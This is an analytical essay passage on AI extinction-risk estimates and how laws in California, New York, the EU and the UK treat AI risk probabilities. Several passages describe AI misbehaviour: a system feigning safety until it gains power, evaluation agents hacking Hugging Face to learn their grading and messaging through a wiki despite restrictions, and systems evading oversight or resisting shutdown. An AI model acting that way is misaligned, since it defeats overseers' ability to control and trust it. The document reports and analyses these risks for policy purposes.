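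*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, a blog post about effective altruism that doesn't discuss the essay, argues that some people shouldn't calculate with probabilities yet. Its example is a person at a poker table who doesn't know the rules, what is in a deck of cards or even what a card game is. That person should ask questions rather than assign probabilities and choose the bet with the highest expected value. According to the post, forecasts of distant events could be trusted if forecasters were accurate about near-term events, researchers understood why, and the same causes drove distant events. Forecasts of AI extinction have difficulty meeting the last condition, as they do with finding a reference class.

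Studying AI before acting is sensible if the delay does no harm, but a government may lose something by waiting while companies continue to build AI.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends partly on whether new information could change the decision. Suppose an official thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.38% or 3%, and a policy costs 1 unit and yields 1 unit of benefit per percentage point of risk. Adopting it now gives an average net benefit of 0.69 units. If a study first showed which figure was right, the official would adopt the policy only at 3%, gaining 2 units half the time, or 1 unit on average. The study is therefore worth up to 0.31 units. But if the delay made the policy more than about a fifth less effective, acting immediately would be better.

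Narayanan and Kapoor say that little evidence could change anyone's beliefs about extinction from AI. If so, waiting for better estimates would be much less useful. Their advice that governments should respond faster to new evidence makes more sense for harms that become visible before they are irreversible.

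## The essay's authors and the authors of AI 2027

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, includes their objection to extinction estimates in a broader account of AI. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations needed time to build products and change how they worked. Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it.

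Two weeks earlier, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Scott Alexander, had published AI 2027. In that scenario, AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. The two texts became the best-known rival accounts of AI's future, and their authors spent much of 2025 debating each other.

### Asteroids, nuclear war and speculative risks

In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that it might really be zero and that research could find out whether it is. They illustrate the term with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a course that would either hit or miss, and more measurements settled the question. Narayanan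 and Kapoor argue that a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, so further observation won't remove much of the uncertainty.

Their example of misalignment is an AI system told to make paperclips that seizes the world's resources to do so. They doubt that anyone would give such a system that much power, because it would first have to prove itself on less important tasks. A robot that stole paperclips because it was told to get some quickly would be shut down and redesigned. A system could also pretend to be safe until it had enough power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

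In their 2024 essay, they doubted that forecasters could uncover much evidence about extinction. They now think research can show whether the assumptions behind misalignment hold for the systems companies build. These positions are compatible if the evidence has to come from experiments on AI systems rather than from more careful thought by forecasters.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply that Alexander helped write, calls the distinction between speculative and other risks incoherent. It argues that someone who knew the whole future would put the chance of nuclear war at either 0% or 100%, and would do the same for an AI catastrophe. Unknown facts could also be decisive in both cases. For nuclear war, one such fact is whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the lower and upper quartiles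 for a nuclear war before 2050 were 16% and 40%, and two teams of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one.

The reply is right that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of risk, but by its own figures the difference of degree is large. If there has been one nuclear conflict in about 80 years, a simple extrapolation gives a 27% chance of another before 2050, which lies between the Metaculus quartiles. Forecasters have good reasons to adjust that figure, but it gives them a starting point. The upper quartile for nuclear war is 2.5 times the lower one, while among the XPT's AI experts the upper quartile for extinction was 48 times the lower. Ratios tend to be larger for small probabilities, which exaggerates the difference but probably doesn't account for all of it.

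### Neither a calculation nor a compromise

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat their 2024 objections to AI risk estimates and to cost-benefit calculations based on them. They argue that even with better estimates, nobody would know how much a policy would help or whether it would do harm. They also say it is unclear how to quantify the loss when people's freedom is restricted for reasons they can reasonably reject.

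Narayanan and Kapoor say this last concern has already affected politics. A coalition formed in 2024 to oppose California's AI safety bill, and they report that many of the scholars in it thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. They base this on their own experience with the bill's opponents, not on a survey.

A government might instead give each camp part of what it wants. Narayanan and Kapoor think that would usually fail, because a defence against one danger can make another worse. If superintelligence is close, officials may want only a few companies to have powerful AI, so that the government can monitor them. If AI is a normal technology, that concentration is dangerous, because many products would share the flaws of a few models. Releasing models openly would spread power and help defenders, but it could put a superintelligence beyond anyone's control.

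Suppose open releases do 1 unit of good if AI is a normal technology and 100 units of harm if uncontrollable superintelligence is close. The last two columns show the expected result for two different probabilities of superintelligence.

| Policy | AI is normal | Superintelligence is close | Average at a 0.5% chance | Average at a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release all models | +1 | −100 | +0.5 | −1.02 |
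| Release half | +0.5 | −50 | +0.25 | −0.51 |
| Release none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing half the models is never the best choice in this example, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of compromise. But whether to release all of them or none depends on whether the probability is above about 1%, and an official who refuses to estimate it still has to choose. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the −100 is also a guess, since they think restricting access might make a catastrophe more likely. The benefits and harms of a compromise also aren't always proportional to how much it restricts. A delay of a few months might give defenders time to fix the worst weaknesses, with little loss to the public.

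### Resilience and its exception

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who define it as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. A government acts in advance to make shocks less likely to cause harm and to limit the damage when they do. The measures fall into four groups:

- Protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
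- Building the capacity to respond, through research, technical expertise in government and transparency rules for AI developers.
- Setting up direct defences, including early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers.
- Spreading power over AI, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

They describe the first three as "no regret" policies that help whatever happens with AI. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. This is an exception to their rule that policies should do no harm if their main assumptions prove wrong. Recommending it makes sense only if they judge superintelligence unlikely enough for the benefits to outweigh the danger, and that is a judgement about probability even without a number.

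Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. For example, little is known about how criminals use AI, because databases of incidents rely on news reports. Governments could pay for better research, require companies to report failures, and tell researchers what kinds of evidence would help officials decide. They could also judge each policy partly by how much they would learn from it. For instance, open models let more outsiders study the risks but are harder to monitor for misuse than closed ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend adversarial collaborations between researchers who disagree, although one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023 barely brought the two sides closer.

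The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI widely helps a government respond to shocks. It suggests that officials tightening sanctions on terrorists after an attack would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also denies wanting to ban open models while leaving companies alone. It expects companies' own systems to become dangerous first, and would focus on regulating those companies and on treaties between countries. That removes only some of the conflict Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because open models could become as dangerous later.

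### Which objections concern policy

The reply criticises six claims that it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor. Only the last two directly concern how governments should handle uncertain risks.

| Claim | Main objection | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI will spread slowly | People start using it without waiting for their institutions | Speed |
| The outside world limits AI progress | AI systems may learn to need much less data | Speed |
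| Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible | There is no reason to think human ability is the limit | How capable AI can become |
| People can control AI without aligning it | Controls will fail against far more capable systems | Safety methods |
| Speculative risks deserve less attention | Uncertainty is not a reason to assume safety | Probabilities and policy |
| Distant risks need no preparation yet | Some early precautions are worthwhile even decades ahead | Policy |

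The first four still matter indirectly, because anyone who accepted the objections to them would probably raise their estimate of the risk. But they don't provide a method for calculating that estimate, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor asked for in 2024.

The AI Futures Project cites a Tyler Cowen article from 3 March 2020 to show the danger of dismissing speculative risks. Cowen described one group of people who extrapolated the growth in Covid-19 cases and expected a pandemic, and another who thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. The second group was wrong. The project's argument resembles Alexander's earlier one about the safe uncertainty fallacy. The project also acknowledges that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910.

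Covid-19 is a favourable example for the AI Futures Project, because earlier pandemics and daily case counts gave people data to extrapolate from. The reply also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly say governments should neglect speculative risks. Most of their recommendations would help governments prepare for misalignment as well as misuse. The criticism is fairer when applied to their support for open models, where they accept some extra danger if superintelligence arrives.

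A harder objection for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer is that their criticisms also apply to policies they support. They want governments to deal with inequality and the loss of social trust, but nobody has a precise model of how AI affects trust, and rules against discrimination also limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that some people reject. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to precedents such as the hardships of the Industrial Revolution. But in 2024 they said that past breakthroughs and disasters could offer qualitative lessons about AI extinction, though not probabilities. If qualitative lessons are enough to justify acting on inequality, they need to explain why similar lessons can't justify some action on extinction. Their best explanation is that the restrictions proposed to prevent extinction are more severe, but that is an argument about how much a policy restricts people, not about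 the quality of the evidence.

The AI Futures Project also complains that it could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to say when AI might stop being a normal technology. It guesses that they mean 50 to 100 years, based on their comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electricity. It argues that even a crisis that far away would justify some preparation, and cites antibiotic resistance and climate change as problems that earlier generations could have reduced more easily.

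### An answer, but not to every point

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) responded on 9 September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that Alexander's reply "mostly talks past us" and that they would not answer it point by point. They discussed the speed of adoption, recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their own successors) and the limits of human ability. They did not address the objections to the idea of speculative risk or the charge of inconsistency.

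They also explain why they give no scenarios for 2035 or 2045, which the AI 2027 authors had asked for. They argue that predictions of technical progress can be good, but that AI's effects on society depend on what people and institutions do. They cite the 2021 forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI 2027 author, for the years up to 2026. His technical predictions were "eerily accurate", but his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded. This is one person's record, but it is a useful warning because an extinction estimate depends on both kinds of prediction.

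The two camps also disagree about how AI is being used now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys may have asked different questions, but researchers can measure doctors' use of AI, unlike the chance of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the field should put more effort into measuring what AI is doing now. They plan to turn their own evaluation project into an early warning system for important new abilities.

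They admit that if they are wrong, they expect to be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. They also admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. The footnote is a conditional forecast without numbers. A government that took it seriously would want to know how likely recursive self-improvement is, and how much more likely it would make a catastrophe.

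### What both camps signed

Members of the two camps met at a workshop in July 2025 and spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published in the magazine Asterisk on 12 November, sets out what they agreed on. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote it with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of AI 2027, and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who organised the group and wrote the first draft.

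Much of the text depends on the concept of "strong AGI", meaning AI systems that can do almost everything people can do at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. The table lists the propositions relevant to forecasting or policy.

| Both camps agree | Conditions and remaining disagreements |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI | The AI 2027 authors think this may stop being true somewhat earlier |
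| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | The AI 2027 authors think it more likely than not; Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow learning from the real world to prevent it |
| AI will probably match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years | They disagree about how much this reveals about real work |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | The AI 2027 authors agree "only barely" |
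| People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly | The AI 2027 authors expect controls to fail against strong AGI unless researchers solve alignment |
| Current AI should not control critical systems on its own | The AI 2027 authors might allow it later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test systems during and after training | None recorded |
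| Governments need the expertise to track AI | None recorded |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | This does not mean spreading it as fast as possible |
| Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | They disagree about whether automated AI research would cause very rapid progress |

The text includes no probability of extinction from either camp. It describes secret, rapid progress as "potentially catastrophic" but gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. People who disagree deeply about the danger could therefore agree on several policies without agreeing on p(doom) or even stating their estimates of it.

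This supports the 2024 essay's preference for policies that suit many risk estimates. It also shows that Narayanan and Kapoor will accept some compulsion, such as requiring companies to disclose their safety measures, without a reliable probability of extinction.

But the list leaves out the policies that divide the camps most, including limits on open models and licences for powerful systems. The case for those policies depends much more on how large the risk is. The AI Futures Project had described Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies and 25% opponents, and most of the policies that depend on probabilities fall in the 25% where the two sides disagree.

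Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, give median dates for strong AGI. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. They attribute the changes to events and to improvements in their model. Shifts of two to four years in seven months show that policymakers should put little weight on one exact date.

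### Changes in 2026

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor set out a more graded view of restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of AI's economic effects but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by how much it relies on harms that haven't happened, burdens people who didn't cause those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They say more extraordinary interventions need stronger justification. They place voluntary testing before release low on this scale and say it could give defenders time to prepare. They also accept that precaution is sometimes warranted.

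The essay is less reassuring about the near future than its authors' earlier work. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and they say poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from cyberattacks. They still prefer resilience, because they think openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can't gain much time. But they admit that resilience needs cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is not very good at. They had seen no concrete federal action even on the transparency and auditing proposals that both camps support.

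Their treatment of recursive self-improvement also changed. In September 2025 they explained that they seldom discussed it because they didn't expect it to produce superintelligence. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously and that his framework holds "unless and until" it or something similar causes a sudden break. The keynote was mainly about jobs, and he still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about", but expected AI's large effects to take decades.

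None of this means Narayanan and Kapoor accept extinction probabilities. In August 2026 they still listed the 2024 essay among the foundational works in *The newsletter at a glance*.

Evidence about real AI systems escaping control emerged that summer. Hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Other agents used an old wiki to exchange messages despite restrictions on communicating. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded on 14 September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, a piece of more than 13,000 words that they called their most substantial writing on AI safety since the original essay. They present their view as a middle ground between the views of cybersecurity specialists and those of the AI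 safety community, which has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment.

The incidents count against two of their claims from 2025. They had argued that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not while companies develop it, but these agents attacked another company while OpenAI was still testing them. They had also written that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Still, agents that break into a company's computers are far from able to kill everyone, and the attack doesn't provide a probability that later systems could.

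It is also unclear how far the incidents should change anyone's estimate. In their joint text, the two camps called for measurements that would show which account of AI was right, but they did not set a threshold at which either side would change its mind. As a result, someone who already feared misalignment can see the attack as an early warning, while someone who trusts ordinary security can blame a badly isolated test.

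## How laws, official reports and AI companies use such probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor assumed in their 2024 essay that extinction probabilities were influencing policy. Their best-known example, Lina Khan's p(doom) of 15%, shows that a senior official thought about AI in these terms, but not that the number affected anything her agency did. The rules governments adopted over the next two years are a better test. They rely mostly on how much harm an AI model might cause and on what it can do, and where they mention probability, they seldom require a figure.

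### California and New York

When the essay appeared, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, an AI safety bill covering models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. A State Assembly committee analysis described the bill's purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The analysis also quoted a June 2024 open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees complained that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about the risks. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

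SB 1047 is good evidence for part of the essay's premise, because it would have given companies duties to prevent harms that nobody had yet seen. But in this passage the committee relied on insiders' warnings and on what future models might be able to do, and gave no probability of catastrophe. Legislators who feared a disaster might have supported the same bill even if nobody had ever published a p(doom).

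A year later California enacted a milder law, SB 53. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on an advanced model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

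- Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- Evade the control of its developer or user.

The last item puts into law the central fear in most arguments about extinction. However, the definition's threshold of 50 deaths is far below extinction, which would kill about 8 billion people. A legislator who considers extinction from AI impossible could still vote for the law, because one very expensive cyberattack would meet the definition.

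The phrase "foreseeable and material" requires a judgement about likelihood, but the law attaches no percentage to it. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a $1 billion cyberattack. The expected loss is $1 million, which one lawyer might call material and another might not. At a 1-in-10 chance, the expected loss is $100 million, which few people would hesitate to call material. Hickman's complaint about vague words applies here, because two companies could read the definition differently without either noticing. A numerical limit would remove that ambiguity, but companies would then need a way to estimate the probability.

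The law mainly requires disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they test models for those capabilities and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Companies choose their own thresholds. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. These requirements resemble the disclosure rules that Narayanan and Kapoor later endorsed with the AI 2027 team.

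SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that puts a risk at 0.01% would therefore need reasonable grounds for the figure. The rule may encourage companies to use words instead of numbers, because critics have less to check when a company calls a risk "low".

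Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. From 2027 the office will produce an annual report that combines the incidents without naming the companies. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring or controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such reports would be directly relevant to whether people can control AI systems.

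They still wouldn't supply the missing reference class for extinction. Extrapolating from incidents with 50 deaths to one that kills everybody would mean extending a trend by more than eight orders of magnitude, even further than in titotal's terrorism example. There may also be very few incidents with even 50 deaths.

New York's law closely follows California's. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Morrison Foerster finds in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* that the two states' laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

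### Probability and severity in the European Code

European law makes probability harder to avoid, because the EU's AI Act defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. The Act places extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models. Companies can meet those obligations by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025. Independent experts led the drafting of the relevant part, the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

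Under the chapter, companies "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. It then gives them a wide choice of formats:

| Type of estimate | Example in the Code |
|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "moderate" or "critical" |
| Qualitative matrix | "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" |
| Quantitative matrix | A range of percentages and a range of damage in euros |

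A company can therefore comply without giving any numbers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says this step "quantifies" probability and severity, but later acknowledges that companies may use qualitative formats. It considers this step and the requirement to set out the pathways by which a model could cause harm a major advance on what companies did before.

Verbal ratings such as "unlikely" avoid the false precision that critics of p(doom) dislike, but they need as much evidence as numbers do. The chapter meets this need better than most published extinction estimates do, because it requires companies to support their ratings with model tests, detailed scenarios and information such as past incidents, expert interviews and forecasts of general trends.

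A European regulator's task is also narrower than a forecaster's. The regulator has to decide about one model that a company wants to release now, while an estimate of extinction risk by 2100 covers every model that any company might build before then. Even if everyone agreed that the risk by 2100 was 3%, that figure wouldn't show how much of the risk came from this model, or how much the company could reduce it by adding safeguards.

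The Code also differs from Narayanan and Kapoor on what to do when evidence is missing. Signatories recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. Before releasing a model, a company must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This reverses Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof, because the developer must justify accepting the risks and officials don't first have to establish a probability of catastrophe.

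### Capability thresholds inside companies

According to the legislative findings in SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily before California required them, although their reporting was inconsistent. The usual method is to decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards each would require. The European Code turns this into a procedure:

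1. The company defines a series of risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and must depend on what the model can do. The company may add estimates of risk but doesn't have to.
2. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, so that the company has decided on a response before it needs one.
3. The company tests the model, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risks are acceptable.
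4. If they aren't, it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The company must use tiers for the most serious risks that the Code names, but it may use different criteria for other systemic risks if tiers are unsuitable.

Capabilities are much easier to check than probabilities. Suppose a model reaches a company's capability tier when it completes half of a set of difficult cyberattacks. Evaluators can have the model attempt the attacks and see whether it completes 30% or 60% of them. They can't test in the same way how likely someone is to use the model to cause a disaster.

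But the company still needs a view about that likelihood to decide where to set the tier. It could have chosen 20% or 80% instead of half, and the right choice depends on how quickly the danger grows as models improve. Safeguards raise the same problem. If a model beyond the tier would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and safeguards cut that by nine-tenths, the remaining chance is 1 in 10,000. The Code initially leaves the company to decide whether this is acceptable and asks it to explain its reasons, but doesn't state a tolerable level of risk.

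The safety margin has to allow for ways an assessment can fail, such as the model improving after the tests, evaluators failing to bring out its full abilities, or users getting around the safeguards. Companies must also consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company whose predictions have been too low, as the XPT participants' were on AI benchmarks, has a reason to leave a wider margin.

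A company may also have to review its framework early after a serious incident or near miss, including one involving another company's similar model, if the incident suggests that the risks of its own models are unacceptable. A company that follows the Code may therefore have to stop a release because a model reached a tier or because of an incident or near miss, and neither reason requires an estimate of the chance of human extinction.

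Forecasting has its clearest role in a less prominent requirement that companies estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution and may draw on surveys and combined forecasts, but they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. Narayanan and Kapoor supported this kind of milestone forecast in 2024.

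If ten companies each made such a forecast for four risks each year, that would make 40 forecasts. Many would be related, because companies use similar methods and watch each other's progress. Even so, a few years of results could show whether a company always predicted that dangerous abilities would arrive later than they did, though not whether those abilities lead to catastrophe.

The AI Office receives the unredacted frameworks and could keep these records, but it may lack the staff to use them well. The experts who chaired the drafting warned in their statement to the European Commission that nobody at the office had the job of following trends in frontier AI and considering what they meant for its work. They asked for a dedicated foresight unit.

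The chairs also worried about the rule that decides which companies the obligations cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The chairs had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the limit within a few years. California set a limit ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Training operations are easy to count, and using them avoids arguments about probability, but a fixed limit gradually stops identifying the most dangerous models as the technology improves.

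### Percentages in the British risk register

The British government publishes probabilities of national disasters. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which came out on 14 July, covers 95 risks and scenarios. According to the accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials assign each risk to one of five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, or above 25%. The bands cover the next two years for malicious acts such as terrorism and the next five years for everything else. Officials also grade the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen gets a likelihood of 5% to 25% and the highest impact grade.

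AI has no such score of its own. The register gives likelihoods to acute risks, which are time-limited events that demand an emergency response. The UK government classes AI, like climate change and antibiotic resistance, as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or people's way of life. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 such risks and says that their nature makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". Officials instead reviewed evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another.

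Of these governments, Britain comes closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, but for a different reason. British officials avoid probabilities for AI because they see it as a continuing process, for which a single chance of occurrence makes little sense, not because the available estimates are unreliable. They do score some rare or unfamiliar events in the register's matrix, such as a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, even though forecasters have very few past cases to guide them.

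The classification also decides which questions officials ask. AI spreads through the economy gradually, but an AI system that escapes its developer's control on a particular day could be an acute event. In February 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to including them. His reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), said that the 2025 register already treated AI as a chronic risk and that a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, included loss-of-control scenarios, but it gave no likelihood for them.

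The next table shows roughly where the disputed estimates would fall on the register's scale. It spreads each one evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 and converts it into a chance over five years. The last row also counts a near-permanent collapse of civilisation.

| Estimate of the risk by 2100 | Chance over five years | Register band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (XPT superforecasters, median) | 0.02% | Below 0.2% |
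| 3% (XPT AI experts, median) | Just under 0.2% | Below 0.2% |
| 12% (XPT AI experts, upper quartile) | 0.8% | 0.2% to 1% |
| 20% (follow-up concerned group, final median) | 1.4% | 1% to 5% |

The two XPT medians fall in the same band. The XPT's figures for the next five years should be even lower than the table suggests, because both groups expected advanced AI to arrive decades later. The gap between the medians would therefore not change the score used for five-year emergency planning. It would matter much more to a government deciding whether to restrict AI for the rest of the century.

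The scale for impact is just as coarse. Its highest grade includes disasters that kill large numbers of people, so human extinction could not score higher. A small chance of extinction would therefore rank below a larger chance of a severe pandemic, even though extinction would kill far more people. Officials might not score extinction at all, since they plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario" that leaves out highly unlikely extremes. Forecasters disagree about whether extinction from AI is that unlikely.

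AI can still affect the register's percentages indirectly. Officials have to show how chronic risks change acute ones, and according to the guide, AI can make cyberattacks faster, more efficient and easier to launch. The UK government also prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as the loss of essential services, because it can't predict exactly how any disaster will unfold. This preparation resembles the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it helps whether a storm or an AI-assisted attack causes a power cut.

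### An official report without an official number

The International AI Safety Report is the main attempt to give governments a shared scientific account of AI's dangers. Independent experts wrote the second edition, which appeared in February 2026. Its introduction says that understanding the risks clearly will allow institutions to act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". However, the experts could not agree on how likely loss of control is. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes the report's caution that experts' views on such scenarios vary widely, and mentions no figure that the report adopts.

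An average would have hidden the disagreement. If half the experts said 0.1% and half said 20%, the mean would be about 10%, a figure that none of them believed. Reporting the disagreement gives officials what Friedman and Zeckhauser call the range of reasonable opinion. That range is less helpful to an official who has to choose between an expensive precaution and a cheap one. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*.

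The report does describe how people could lose control of AI systems, which might happen if the systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Evaluators can test for each of these abilities without agreeing on a p(doom), and a government could write a rule that takes effect when a system has them.
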